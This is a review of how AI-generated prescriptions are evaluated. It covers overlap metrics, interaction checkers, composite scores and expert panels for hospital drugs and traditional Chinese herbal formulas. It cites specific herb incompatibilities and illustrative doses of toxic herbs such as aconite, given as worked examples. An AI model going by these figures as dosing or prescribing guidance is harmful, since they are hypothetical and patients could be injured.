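# Expert review of AI-generated medical prescriptions

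## AI-generated prescriptions and the people who check them

Computer scientists have spent roughly a decade building systems that generate prescriptions from patient records. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) traces the work back to LEAP, a 2017 model that generated drug combinations for patients with several diseases at once. Many newer systems use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and generate it piece by piece. Some of these systems propose conventional drugs, mostly for hospital patients. Others work in traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), which treats patients largely with formulas combining several herbs.

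A candidate prescription is a treatment that an AI system proposes and no clinician has yet accepted. A reference prescription is what a doctor actually wrote for the same patient. Researchers usually score the candidate by its overlap with the reference, using measures such as recall (the share of the doctor's items that the candidate also contains) and F1, which also penalizes items the doctor did not prescribe. The reference records one doctor's decision, and another competent doctor might have decided differently. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heart failure, where metoprolol and carvedilol are both acceptable. A system that proposes one when the doctor prescribed the other scores lower even though its choice is reasonable.

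### What a prescription has to settle

The British Pharmacological Society's *Ten Principles of Good Prescribing* advises prescribers to choose the formulation, dose, frequency, route and duration as well as the drug. Before choosing, the prescriber should find out what else the patient takes and which drugs have harmed them in the past, and should consider whether age, pregnancy or a failing kidney, liver or heart changes the balance of benefit and risk.

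A list of plausible drugs leaves most of a prescription unspecified. Methotrexate, for example, treats rheumatoid arthritis in low oral doses and cancer in high intravenous doses, so the name alone doesn't show which treatment is meant. Many research systems don't even name the drug. They output codes from the ATC classification, an international scheme that groups drugs by therapeutic use, at a level where the anticoagulants heparin and enoxaparin share one code. In *RxEval*, Chen and colleagues point out that the two have different safety profiles, and they treat only heparin as safe in severe kidney impairment.

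The drugs in a prescription also have to be safe together. Two drugs that slow clotting may each suit the patient but cause a bleed when combined. The right combination also changes during a hospital stay. In MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, the sets of drugs that doctors ordered at different moments of the same admission had a mean Jaccard similarity (items shared, divided by all items in either set) of only 0.054. A system that predicts one list for the whole admission, as most benchmarks require, merges many separate decisions.

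### How a system arrives at a candidate

Most research systems for prescribing conventional drugs score every drug class in a fixed list, often of about 150 classes, using the patient's recorded diagnoses, procedures and earlier drugs. They then select the classes that score above a threshold, or a set number of the highest-scoring ones.

A recent example shows where a score comes from. Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, first estimate from the patient's own record a probability π that the patient should receive a given drug. Their system then looks up earlier patients in a similar condition and computes the weighted share ȳ of them who received it. It blends the two figures as

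p = (π + s·ȳ) / (1 + s)

where s is a learned weight between 0 and 4. Suppose the record alone gives a drug a probability of 0.3 and 80% of the similar patients received it. With s = 1 the blend is 0.55, and with s = 3 it is about 0.68. Later stages adjust the figure for the other drugs in the set and for how often the drug accompanies these diagnoses across the whole training data. The last of these adjustments can multiply or divide the odds by at most e², about 7.4, so it can overturn a close call but not a confident one.

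Ranking works poorly for drugs that few patients receive. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on an older release of the same database, seven established models reached a Jaccard similarity of about 1 to 10% on the rarest group of drugs, compared with 45 to 59% on the most common group.

A language model can instead write the whole prescription, including doses. In *TCM-FTP*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) turned each of 16,896 herbal prescriptions into a string of herbs and doses and trained a model to generate that string from the patient's symptoms. They also shuffled the herbs in each prescription up to 50 times so that the model would not learn their order, which carries no meaning.

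In *Lingdan-V2*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a reinforcement learning stage in which the model generates eight prescriptions for the same case and training favours those with higher rewards. Nearly all the reward comes from agreement with the reference herbs. This is an efficient training signal, but it pushes the model towards what the recorded doctor did, including the doctor's habits and mistakes.

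A model that writes prescriptions freely can also depart from the evidence. In *Patient-Conditioned Dual Hypergraph Reasoning for Auditable Traditional Chinese Medicine Prescription Support*, Nie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5, a general language model, on 300 TCM cases. Its herb F1 was 0.26 when it wrote prescriptions directly and 0.31 when it was given similar past cases and chose from a list of candidate herbs. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and much stronger models have followed, so the gap may be different today.

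Retrieval of past cases can carry most of the load by itself. In the same experiments, simply looking up similar cases scored 0.31 as well, and removing the retrieval path from the authors' own system hurt it more than removing any other single source of evidence. The obvious danger is that the system hands every patient whatever most similar patients got. Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, call this majority bias, and try to counter it in steps:

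1. A language model drafts a prescription from the current clinical note and up to three earlier visits.
2. It picks out specific phrases in the note, such as "weakness in hands", and retrieves patients whose notes match each phrase.
3. It extracts only the drugs that those patients' doctors gave for that complaint.
4. It revises the draft. Keeping current drugs is the default, and adding or removing one requires explicit evidence.

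On records of Parkinson's disease patients from a Korean hospital, this approach scored an F1 of 80.8 out of 100, while copying the drug list from the patient's previous visit scored 80.1. In a stable chronic disease, a high score may mostly reflect how seldom doctors change the prescription. On the more varied MIMIC-IV patients, the approach scored 47.2 and copying scored 40.6.

### Screening for forbidden combinations

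A separate program can check any candidate prescription against a list of drug pairs that should not be taken together. Agarwal and colleagues use a list that flags 1,425 pairs among 151 drugs, about one possible pair in eight. The simplest repair starts with the top-scoring drugs, removes the lower-scoring drug from a flagged pair, and repeats this until the number of flagged pairs is within a set limit. It then fills the empty places with the next-highest-scoring drugs that stay within the limit.

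Repairing a prescription one drug at a time can discard good treatment. Suppose a patient should get two drugs, and no pair flagged for an interaction is allowed. Drug A scores 0.9, B and C score 0.8 each, D scores 0.2, and A interacts with both B and C. The repair starts with A and B, removes B, cannot add C because of A, and ends with A and D, which total 1.1. B and C together would have scored 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues therefore solve for the whole set at once, which raised the Jaccard similarity with the doctors' prescriptions from 0.379 to 0.403 at their strictest limit.

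Even the strictest limit allowed 8% of drug pairs to interact. An average set of 27 drugs has 351 pairs, so a "safe" set could contain 28 flagged pairs. Agarwal and colleagues specify that by safety they mean only this limit. *GRAIN* (2026) objects that interaction lists usually link interactions to drug codes rather than to the active ingredients that cause them. The lists also don't show whether the dose is right or whether the patient needed the drug.

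### Prescribing in traditional Chinese medicine

TCM practitioners reason in a fixed sequence called *li-fa-fang-yao*. They look at the patient (especially the tongue), listen and smell, ask questions and take the pulse. From these signs they identify a syndrome, a pattern in TCM's own theory of the body such as "liver qi stagnation with spleen deficiency". This step is called syndrome differentiation. They then choose a treatment principle for the syndrome, here to "course the liver and fortify the spleen", and a formula that follows the principle. In the formula, a king herb treats the main syndrome, ministers support it, assistants treat secondary symptoms or reduce toxicity, and couriers guide or harmonise the other herbs. The practitioner then sets a dose for each herb and checks for pairs of herbs that must not be combined. At the next visit, the practitioner adjusts the formula to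 changes in the patient, for example by removing a heat-clearing herb if the "heat" has gone.

Formulas commonly have about 5 to 15 herbs. The 178 classic formulas in *Understanding the ancient classic and famous prescriptions* average 6.6, but prescriptions in practice can be much longer. The digestive-disease prescriptions that Zhou and colleagues collected from a Beijing hospital average 24.

*Food and medicine homology* gives the two traditional TCM lists of incompatible herbs. The Eighteen Incompatibilities cover eighteen herbs. Liquorice must not be combined with gansui, daji, haizao or yuanhua; aconite must not be combined with beimu, gualou, banxia, bailian or baiji; and lilu must not be combined with ginseng, shashen, danshen, xuanshen, xixin or baishao. The Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms add ten pairs, including cloves with yujin and ginseng with wulingzhi.

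Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, built a checker from these lists. A prescription starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.5 for a pair from the Eighteen, 0.3 for a pair from the Nineteen and 0.1 for a highly toxic herb. The program also translates alternative names, so that it recognizes processed aconite listed under another name. The checker cannot determine whether a cooling herb suits a patient with a "cold" syndrome, and it does not check whether a dose is safe.

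The same team tried training the models to follow the rules, and tested them with 53 prompts designed to provoke violations. In the last training stage, one model's violation rate fell from 11.5% to 3.8%, while another's rose from 13.2% to 18.9%. The team concluded that checking the output afterwards is simpler and more reliable for fixed rules, and their results support this.

They also overstate the rules by calling them pharmacological facts. The Chinese Pharmacopoeia, the country's official drug standard, prohibits the eighteen combinations in prescriptions. But *Licorice-Yuanhua Herbal Pair Induces Ileum Injuries* names several classical formulas in clinical use that contain them, including Gansui Banxia Decoction. A rat study of that decoction, *Kansui-liquorice enhances the “water-expelling” effect of Gansui Banxia decoction*, concludes that gansui and liquorice are not absolutely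 incompatible, and according to *In Vitro Nephrotoxicity Induced by Herb-Herb Interaction*, pharmacologists have not reached agreement on the theory. One rat study doesn't justify removing a prohibition from a checker, but the dispute is a reason for the checker to flag the pair to a clinician, who may know why it is there, rather than silently delete a herb.

Zhou and colleagues cite a shortage of practitioners, and the years it takes to train one, as a reason for the large amount of work on generated prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine (TCM). Hua and colleagues add a more technical reason: once a program has standardised the herb names, it can compare a generated prescription with the doctor's, herb by herb and dose by dose. Most medical advice can't be checked automatically like this, and such checks are very useful in machine learning. In *Large language models in traditional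 Chinese medicine*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found ten studies of language models in TCM published up to June 2024. By 2025 there was a public competition covering syndrome differentiation and herbal prescription generation (*Overview of CHIP 2025 Shared Task 2*, 2025).

None of this shows whether the formulas work. A model can perfectly reproduce a formula that does nothing for a patient's stomach pain. Nie and colleagues say they do not offer their results as evidence of clinical efficacy. Testing efficacy requires trials that compare patients who take the formula with patients who do not.

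### Three kinds of reviewer

Because the prescriber at the point of care has the patient in the room, only this reviewer can ask about a rash from last year's antibiotic or an herbal tea missing from the record, or readily examine the patient again. The prescriber is probably also the busiest person to review the AI-generated prescription.

The pharmacist then checks the order before the medicine reaches the patient, usually using only the order and whatever part of the record is available. In its *Recommendations to Enhance Accuracy of Prescription/Medication Order Writing*, NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, asks prescribers to include the patient's age, the weight when appropriate, and a brief note of purpose so that the pharmacist can double-check the drug and dose. If anything is missing or questionable, the pharmacist should contact the prescriber. This assumes that the prescriber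 knows the reasons for the order, but a clinician who merely accepted an AI's proposal may not.

A research panel scores AI outputs afterwards, when no patient's treatment depends on them. Zhou and colleagues had five experts in traditional Chinese medicine rate prescriptions for 20 cases, from 0 to 5, on how well the herbs fitted the symptoms and each other. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five senior experts scored anonymised reports from models and physicians on nine dimensions. A panel can take its time and work without knowing who wrote what. However, it sees only the written case and never learns how the prescription would have affected the patient.

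### Four ways to divide the work

The same model can be fairly harmless or quite dangerous depending on where the clinician stands in the process.

In the most cautious arrangement, a doctor writes the prescription and the program checks it. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compares language models with clinical pharmacists at this task. If the program misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it, provided nobody has become less careful because of the program. False alarms take time, and enough of them lead people to ignore real warnings.

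In the next arrangement, a clinician decides what to prescribe after seeing the tool's suggestion. The suggestion can bring up a treatment they had not considered, but it can also anchor them to a bad one. People tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

The tool can also draft a complete order for a clinician to sign. Formally, this hardly differs from proposing a prescription, since both count as decision support and a licensed person still approves every prescription. In practice, someone has to turn a proposal into an order, while a finished draft needs only a signature, so approval becomes the easiest option. How reliable the signature is as a check depends on how many drafts the clinician has to get through in an hour.

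In the last arrangement, autonomous prescribing, the tool's prescriptions take effect before any clinician has approved them. A clinician audits some of them later, or nobody does. The law restricts this practice. An audit can still find a pattern of errors and protect later patients, but it comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong dose. Nie and colleagues rule out this use for their own system and intend a clinician to review its output.

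## Comparing generated prescriptions with the ones doctors wrote

Developers usually score a system on old patient records long before a clinician reviews its prescriptions. They hide the doctor's prescription, have the system write its own from the rest of the record, and use a program to count the matching items. The count takes little effort and is repeatable, so a team can run it on thousands of patients every time it changes the system. But it measures agreement with one doctor, and a prescription that closely matches the doctor's can still be dangerous.

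### The formulas

The program treats both prescriptions as sets, so the order of the items doesn't matter. If the candidate has c items, the reference has r, and m items appear in both, then

precision = m / c

recall = m / r

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

Jaccard = m / (c + r − m)

For any single prescription, Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank candidates in the same order. Reporting gains on both therefore adds little evidence beyond reporting a gain on one.

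Some systems rank items instead of writing a prescription. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Syndrome-aware Herb Recommendation with Multi-Graph Convolution Network*, trained a network that scores every herb for a patient's set of symptoms. Researchers evaluate ranked lists by recall in the top K, which is the number of reference items among the K highest-ranked ones, divided by r. Recall depends heavily on K. If the doctor prescribed ten herbs, a top-5 list can recover at most half of them, while a top-20 list has twice as many herbs as the prescription, which makes high recall easier.

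The common measure for doses is the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the proposed and recorded doses over the m matched items.

Papers also differ in how they average over patients. *RoKEPG* (Pu, Mi and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that generates TCM prescriptions and reports an F1 of 25.9 out of 100, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. *RxEval* (Chen and colleagues) calculates F1 for each question and then averages. Its best model gets 77.1 this way and would have got about 80 the other way, so a difference of two or three points between papers may come from how they average.

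### Two proposals for one patient

Suppose a doctor prescribed ten herbs, including liquorice, and two systems each propose twelve.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Herbs that match the doctor's | 6 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Jaccard | 0.375 | 0.57 |
| Forbidden pair | none | liquorice with gansui |

B scores best on every overlap metric. Like the doctor's prescription, it contains liquorice, but one of its four extra herbs is gansui, which the Eighteen Incompatibilities forbid combining with liquorice. F1 penalizes the gansui only as much as any other extra herb. Deleting it would raise B's F1 from 0.73 to 0.76, and so would deleting a harmless extra herb instead.

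The dose error can mislead in the same way. If A gets each of its six matched doses wrong by 3 grams, its mean error is 3 grams. Suppose B gets seven of its eight matched doses exactly right, but proposes 30 grams of aconite, a toxic herb, where the doctor wrote 10. B's mean error is 20 / 8 = 2.5 grams, so B again scores better. The dose of gansui doesn't count, because the doctor didn't prescribe any.

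### Results for herbal prescriptions

Nie and colleagues compared more than twenty methods on 300 TCM cases, testing each method on cases left out of its training data. The crudest method, which prescribes the most common herbs in the training data regardless of the patient, reached a herb F1 of 0.18. Their own method did best, averaging 0.311 over three runs, but this was only slightly better than copying herbs from similar past cases. On a ten-herb prescription, the best method would match roughly three herbs and the crudest two.

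Errors in diagnosis explain little of the difference between the system's prescriptions and the doctors'. The system's herb F1 was 0.310 when it received the recorded syndrome and treatment principle, and 0.304 when it had to predict the syndrome itself. So even when it starts from the same syndrome and principle as the doctor, it chooses mostly different herbs. Some of those herbs are probably poor choices and some are reasonable alternatives, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. Physicians who reviewed the system's prescriptions for another group of patients accepted far more of them than its herb F1 would suggest.

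Hua and colleagues trained Lingdan-V2, a family of TCM models, directly on agreement with doctors' prescriptions. On a test set of 4,348 cases of digestive disease, the largest model's recall rose from 27.1 before the reinforcement learning stage to 55.4 after it, while precision barely changed (52.0 to 51.8). F1 rose from 35.1 to 52.8.

Recall divided by precision equals c / r, the length of the candidate relative to the reference. Applied to these averages, the ratio suggests that the model went from writing roughly half as many herbs as the doctor to writing about as many. About half of its herbs matched the doctor's in both cases. Precision normally falls as lists get longer, because a model lists its most confident choices first, so doubling the length without losing precision is a real improvement. However, the 18-point rise in F1 comes mostly from the model picking more herbs, and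 a clinician might misread it as the model picking better ones.

The gain was much smaller on a public benchmark, where F1 rose from 30.9 to 37.0. The training data for the reinforcement stage included 14,363 digestive-disease prescriptions from a single specialist, so part of the larger gain may come from learning one way of treating those diseases. Consistent with this, Hua and colleagues found that the reward was harder to raise when the training cases came from many doctors.

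Doses improved less evenly than herbs. The largest model's mean dose error fell from 5.8 to 4.4, but the middle-sized model's rose from 5.8 to 6.0, even though its herb F1 rose from 34.2 to 50.7. Hua and colleagues also report the cosine similarity of the doses, which treats each prescription as a list of amounts and gives an unmatched herb a dose of zero, so missing and extra herbs affect the score. However, cosine similarity depends only on proportions, so doubling every dose in a prescription doesn't change its score.

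*Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 9* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese competition that used 1,500 real hospital records, 500 of them for testing. Entrants had to choose from 381 herbs, without giving doses, using models of at most 7 billion parameters. Of the 123 teams that registered, 35 reached the final round and eight submitted technical reports. The organisers reran the methods of those eight teams. The prescription score was the average of Jaccard, F1, and a measure of how close the number of herbs was to the doctor's. The eight teams' prescription scores ranged from 0.419 to 0.463.

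Those numbers overstate how closely the generated prescriptions matched the doctors', because the herb count is easy to get nearly right. If a doctor prescribed ten herbs and the system lists ten wrong ones, it scores 0 on Jaccard, 0 on F1 and 1 on the count, which averages to 0.33. If the winning team's counts were typically 85% right, an F1 of about 0.34 would give its score of 0.463. That F1 is close to what Nie and colleagues found on different data, so the competition doesn't show that any team had matched much more than a third of the doctor's herbs.

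### Results for hospital drugs

Research on systems that recommend conventional drugs has mostly used records of hospital admissions. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compare in *RxEval* have 131 to 182 drug categories. Many of these systems are designed to avoid harmful drug combinations as well as match the doctor's prescription. GAMENet, from 2019, built knowledge of drug interactions into the model, SafeDrug added the drugs' molecular structure, and FLAME rewards the model during training for avoiding interactions.

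The usual safety measure in this work is the interaction rate, the number of flagged drug pairs divided by all possible pairs in the recommended set. Agarwal and colleagues apply their 8% limit to this rate.

A rate is a strange way to measure this kind of harm, because adding drugs can lower it. Five drugs make ten pairs, so one flagged pair gives a rate of 10%, which is over the limit. Adding five drugs that interact with nothing brings the total to 45 pairs and lowers the rate to 2.2%. The set then passes, although the patient still takes the two drugs that interact, along with five more that they may not need. The number of flagged pairs, with their severity, would be more useful to a clinician.

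*RxEval* tests language models on single prescribing decisions during a hospital stay. The model is given the patient's history, allergies and home medications, along with everything the hospital recorded up to that moment, and picks from a list of options, each naming a drug, dose and route. The correct options are the orders the doctor placed, and the other five are wrong.

Chen and colleagues used a GPT-5 model to generate the wrong options. The model writes out the steps that lead from the record to the doctor's drug, then ignores or changes one step and prescribes whatever follows. In their example, a scan suggests pneumonia, the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the doctor orders levofloxacin. Ignoring the allergy leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate, which would be reasonable for a patient without the allergy. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate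 and three debatable.

They ran 16 models on 1,547 such questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, 77.1, and chose exactly the right set of options 46.1% of the time. The abstract gives 46.1% as the highest exact-match rate, but the results table has GPT-5 at 48.7% and GPT-5.4 at 47.9%. Scores fell steeply as the number of correct drugs rose. GPT-5 was exactly right on 69.2% of questions with one correct drug and 6.0% of those with seven or more. Models released since then may well score higher.

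In 137 cases, two Gemini Flash models between them chose a drug that the record listed as an allergy. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models no longer did this in 117 of those cases, so many of the errors didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Overlap scores would have penalized most of these errors only lightly. If the doctor ordered two drugs and the model chose both plus one that the patient is allergic to, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

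With multiple-choice questions, a reasonable drug that the doctor didn't choose doesn't count as a mistake. But the format also makes the task easier than prescribing, because the right drug is always among the options, and a clinician starting from a patient has no such list.

### Is recall the right thing to favour?

Pu and colleagues write that recall matters more than precision when a system generates TCM prescriptions. The practical argument for this is that a clinician will edit the output, and it is easier to strike out an unwanted herb than to think of a missing one unprompted.

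Their own results show why recall alone is a poor way to compare models. An older model that treats each herb as a separate yes-or-no decision had a recall of 29.7% and a precision of 10.8%. RoKEPG had nearly the same recall, 29.0%, but a precision of 23.4%. If the reference prescription has seven herbs, both models find about two of them, but the older model also adds about 17 wrong herbs, compared with about seven for RoKEPG. Recall rates the older model slightly higher even though its prescriptions are clearly less useful.

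In *RxEval*, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a higher recall than GPT-5 (71.5 against 69.0) but got the whole set right on only 1.4% of questions, against GPT-5's 48.7%. Recall doesn't penalize wrong selections, so a model that selected every option would score 100.

One compromise is F2, a version of F1 that treats recall as twice as important as precision:

F2 = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)

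The choice between F1 and F2 can reverse a ranking. Among the models that Pu and colleagues tested, S2SA-CS had a precision of 29.6 and a recall of 17.3. It beats the yes-or-no model on F1, 21.8 to 15.9, but loses on F2, 18.9 to 22.0. A team that reports only the measure that favors its system can therefore mislead readers even if all its numbers are correct. RoKEPG beats both models on both measures.

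Tables of model scores can't settle the claim that clinicians can easily strike out extras, and there are reasons to doubt it for herbal formulas. A wrong herb usually looks plausible because the model learned which herbs go together. Herbs also depend on one another. An assistant herb may reduce the toxicity of another, so a clinician who deletes it as superfluous can make the formula worse. Clinicians prone to automation bias will also leave some of the extras in.

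The argument is strongest when the tool offers a short list of options from which the clinician builds a prescription, and weak when it drafts a finished order for signature. An extra drug in a finished order reaches the patient unless someone removes it, so precision matters at least as much in that case.

### What agreement with the doctor leaves out

Each patient in these benchmarks has one reference prescription. Jin and colleagues point out that different TCM doctors may infer different syndromes from the same symptoms, "and thus no standard ground truth exists." In a case from Wang and colleagues' competition, a 79-year-old man had suffered bouts of dizziness for 21 years and now had a tight chest. The doctor recorded a main syndrome of yin deficiency with overactive yang and a secondary one of qi deficiency with blood stasis. The model found only the secondary one, which is the most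 common syndrome in the dataset.

They observe the same bias towards common practice in prescriptions, where models reproduce the dominant schools of TCM and often miss combinations that smaller schools use, even when these are clinically effective. An overlap score makes this worse, because a sound formula from an uncommon school gets almost no credit when the reference comes from a mainstream doctor. If most references come from mainstream doctors, a system is most likely to get a high average by prescribing like them. Disagreement among the reference doctors therefore limits the score that even an excellent system could reach.

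Recall counts every drug or herb equally. Leaving out the king herb, which treats the main syndrome, lowers recall as much as leaving out a courier herb, which harmonises the rest. Similarly, omitting the antibiotic for a hospital patient with sepsis lowers it as much as omitting a laxative. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem in *RxEval* by skipping moments when the doctor only continued home drugs or placed routine orders such as vitamins, so at least one drug in every question responds to something that happened in hospital. However, the other drugs ordered at the same moment still count as much as that one.

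The reference prescription may also be wrong. If a doctor overlooked an allergy, a system that repeated the mistake would get higher recall than one that noticed the allergy and left the drug out. *RxEval* partly guards against this by having a second model check that the record contains evidence for each of the doctor's orders, and it drops the moments that fail. This removes orders that the record can't justify, but plausible mistakes still get through. Most benchmarks built from records don't have this check.

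Counting doses only for matched herbs produces some odd rankings. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, the crudest method, which prescribes common herbs to everyone, had the lowest dose error, at 2.90 compared with 3.81 for the best system. This is probably because it matches only very common herbs, whose doses vary little from doctor to doctor. A system that correctly finds a rarer herb is also scored on a dose that is harder to predict, which raises its average error. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't cover the dose safety of the whole prescription.

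They also gave every system the number of herbs the doctor had prescribed. If the doctor prescribed eleven, the program kept eleven from the candidate. Precision, recall and F1 are then identical for each patient, and the comparison tests only the choice of herbs. That is fair for ranking methods, but a real system also has to decide how many herbs to prescribe. The main fault in Lingdan-V2 before reinforcement learning was that it wrote prescriptions half as long as the doctor's, and a benchmark with this rule would have hidden it.

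Deciding whether two herbs match takes judgement. Hua and colleagues count a match on their clinical test set when one herb's name contains the other's. This rule usefully ignores most differences in how clinics write a name, but it would also match *dihuang* (raw rehmannia) with *shudihuang* (the prepared root), which TCM practitioners use for different purposes.

### A composite score that forgives a forbidden pair

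Some teams respond to these gaps by adding more terms. In *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, Chen and colleagues worked with licensed TCM practitioners on a single prescription score:

score = 0.30 · herb F1 + 0.35 · dose accuracy + 0.15 · Jaccard + 0.10 · herb count + 0.10 · safety

Dose accuracy counts a dose as correct if it is within 40% of the doctor's. The herb count term penalises prescriptions with an implausible number of herbs, such as one or thirty. The safety term is the result from the team's rule checker, which deducts 0.5 for a pair from the Eighteen Incompatibilities.

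One forbidden pair lowers the overall score by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. A system can offset this by getting the dose right for one more herb in seven. The safety term can't go below zero, so a prescription with five forbidden pairs loses 0.10, the same as a prescription with two.

Suppose both proposals from the worked example have a dose accuracy of 0.8 and full marks for herb count. Proposal A, which is safe, then scores 0.70, while proposal B, which contains both liquorice and gansui, scores 0.73. The composite was meant to capture what overlap misses, but it still ranks the prescription that breaks the rule higher.

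The team defends the 0.10 weight on safety by arguing that safety is a precondition, not a measure of quality. Every model had a perfect safety score on the 871 ordinary test cases, so the term couldn't separate good models from bad ones, and the team tested safety with a separate set of prompts that invite violations. This justifies the separate test but not the weight. If every model gets the full 0.10, the term only raises all the scores, and it barely changes for the rare prescription that does contain a forbidden pair.

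The team also calls the safety term a "hard constraint gate", but a gate would reject the prescription. The simplest fix is to leave safety out of the average and report the number of forbidden pairs alongside it.

A second composite in the same paper has a worse problem, because its prescription score comes from the first training stage and stays fixed through all the later ones. The other part of the composite measures how closely the model's written reasoning resembles a reference explanation. Mistral-7B's prescription score fell from 0.701 after the first stage to 0.350 after the last, while its combined score rose to 0.766. The paper's main claim is that this small model beats GPT-5 on all three of the paper's measures. The comparison lists Mistral-7B at its last stage but uses its first-stage prescription score of 0.701. GPT-5 scored 0.664, well above Mistral-7B's last-stage score of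 0.350.

### When the program misreads the prescription

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to 0.350 to their own scoring program, and they have good evidence that it caused at least part of the drop. After the first stage, they trained the models to explain their reasoning before prescribing. The herbs then appeared inside a long structured text, and the program that extracted them often picked up the wrong words.

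Changing the program to take only herb names followed by a dose raised the herb F1 of Mistral-24B from 0.257 to 0.727, although the prescriptions were the same. The scores of three other models rose from between 0.25 and 0.28 to between 0.74 and 0.76. The number of prescriptions with no matching herbs fell from about 400 of 871 to about ten. The correction of 0.47 for Mistral-24B is more than three times the 0.13 gap between the crudest and best methods in the benchmark of Nie and colleagues.

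A mistake this large is easy to catch. Models trained on 40,000 prescriptions appeared to get every herb wrong for nearly half the patients, and reading twenty of those outputs by hand would have shown why. The error is harder to notice when the program misreads only one output in ten, and published scores rarely include an estimate of how often that happens.

The corrected F1 of 0.73 may still be too high. It is far above the 0.53 that Lingdan-V2 reached on its own clinical cases. Chen and colleagues took their records from clinics where patients returned many times, and the data had no reliable patient identifiers. The team removed overlap between training and test cases by matching the text of the records. A later visit by the same patient would have different text but often a similar prescription, so some overlap may remain.

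The dose results are also hard to explain. Mistral-24B now matched more herbs than after the first training stage (0.73 against 0.55), yet its corrected prescription score was lower (0.513 against 0.721). The formula implies that dose accuracy was at least 0.78 after the first stage and at most 0.31 in the corrected reading. Either the new program still lost many of the doses, or the model's dosing got much worse when it was trained to explain its prescriptions. The published scores fit both explanations, though the difference would matter greatly to a patient.

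The faulty extraction also casts doubt on the perfect safety scores. If the rule checker used the same wrong herb lists, it could have missed forbidden pairs in what the model actually prescribed. Its clean results would then be almost no evidence of safety for nearly half of those prescriptions.

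## Expert panels that score generated prescriptions

A clinician can judge whether a substitution in a prescription is sensible or dangerous, which an overlap score doesn't measure, so many teams also ask a few experts to rate a sample of their system's output. The samples are small because expert review is slow. Zhou and colleagues scored 2,057 herbal prescriptions by program but had experts read only 20, citing the doctors' time.

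### Building a panel

Researchers first choose the cases. A random draw from real records shows how a system does on ordinary patients, but a sample of twenty may include no one with failing kidneys or a dangerous drug interaction. Researchers can write difficult cases instead, but the failure rate then depends on how hard they made them and doesn't estimate the rate in everyday care. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, which kept the missing information and distractions that invented cases tend to leave out.

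Next, the researchers remove names, put every prescription in the same layout and shuffle them so that raters don't know which ones a machine wrote. Hiding the source is difficult because language models tend to add explanations and warnings, while doctors write briefly, and a rater who recognises the style is no longer blinded.

The raters need a written rubric that explains what each score means. Some teams also show them what the patient's own doctor prescribed. Seeing that prescription stops raters from scoring purely by personal habit, but it leads them to favour prescriptions that match one doctor's choices, which is the main weakness of the overlap scores.

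An average score of 4 out of 5 means little unless the same raters have scored something else. The most useful comparison is with prescriptions that doctors write for the same written cases, though the result depends on which doctors are chosen. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), experts rated a medical model above human clinicians on three of four scales, but those clinicians were in their first or second year after medical school.

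The raters' expertise matters at least as much. In *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations*, advanced pharmacy students showed no significant ability to spot quality differences that experts saw readily. A panel of junior raters may instead score how well the text reads.

### What the raters judge

Most panels use a Likert scale, on which raters score each prescription from, say, 1 to 5 on several dimensions, such as the choice of herbs or the dose. The scale is quick to use and allows comparison across dimensions, but averaging the scores hides rare dangerous errors. In *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, Chen and colleagues had two raters score 100 cases on five dimensions, and their safest model averaged 4.8 out of 5 for safety. That average could come from 80 fives and 20 fours, or from 95 fives and 5 ones, which would mean five dangerous prescriptions.

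The same panel gave the baseline model only 3.9 for safety. The team attributes this to forbidden herb combinations, but every model had received full marks from the team's rule checker on ordinary cases. Either the checker processed the prescriptions incorrectly or the raters objected to something it doesn't check, such as a toxic dose.

A Likert scale stops being useful when nearly everything gets full marks. In *SafeMed-R1*, the median rating for medical correctness was 5 out of 5 for both the model and the junior clinicians, so the scale could hardly distinguish them.

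Some teams add a list of specific faults to the expert scores. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* did this for diet plans that models wrote for women with a hormonal disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest expert rating, a median of 92.5 out of 100, but five of its six plans contained at least one confirmed red flag.

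Raters can also mark each drug "continue" or "stop". This is close to what a clinician does with a draft order, and it shows which drugs the rater objects to. But the percentage of drugs marked "continue" weights every drug equally, so a regimen with nine suitable drugs and one lethal one scores 90%. Counting errors has a similar problem, because an inconvenient dosing schedule and a fatal overdose may each count as one error.

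Experts can answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether each prescription contains a life-threatening item, but a panel that reviews only a few prescriptions can easily miss rare dangers. If experts flag none of 20 prescriptions, the true rate of life-threatening prescriptions could still be as high as 14%, since a system with that rate would produce 20 clean prescriptions in a row about one time in twenty. The upper limit falls to about 5% with 60 clean prescriptions and 1% with about 300.

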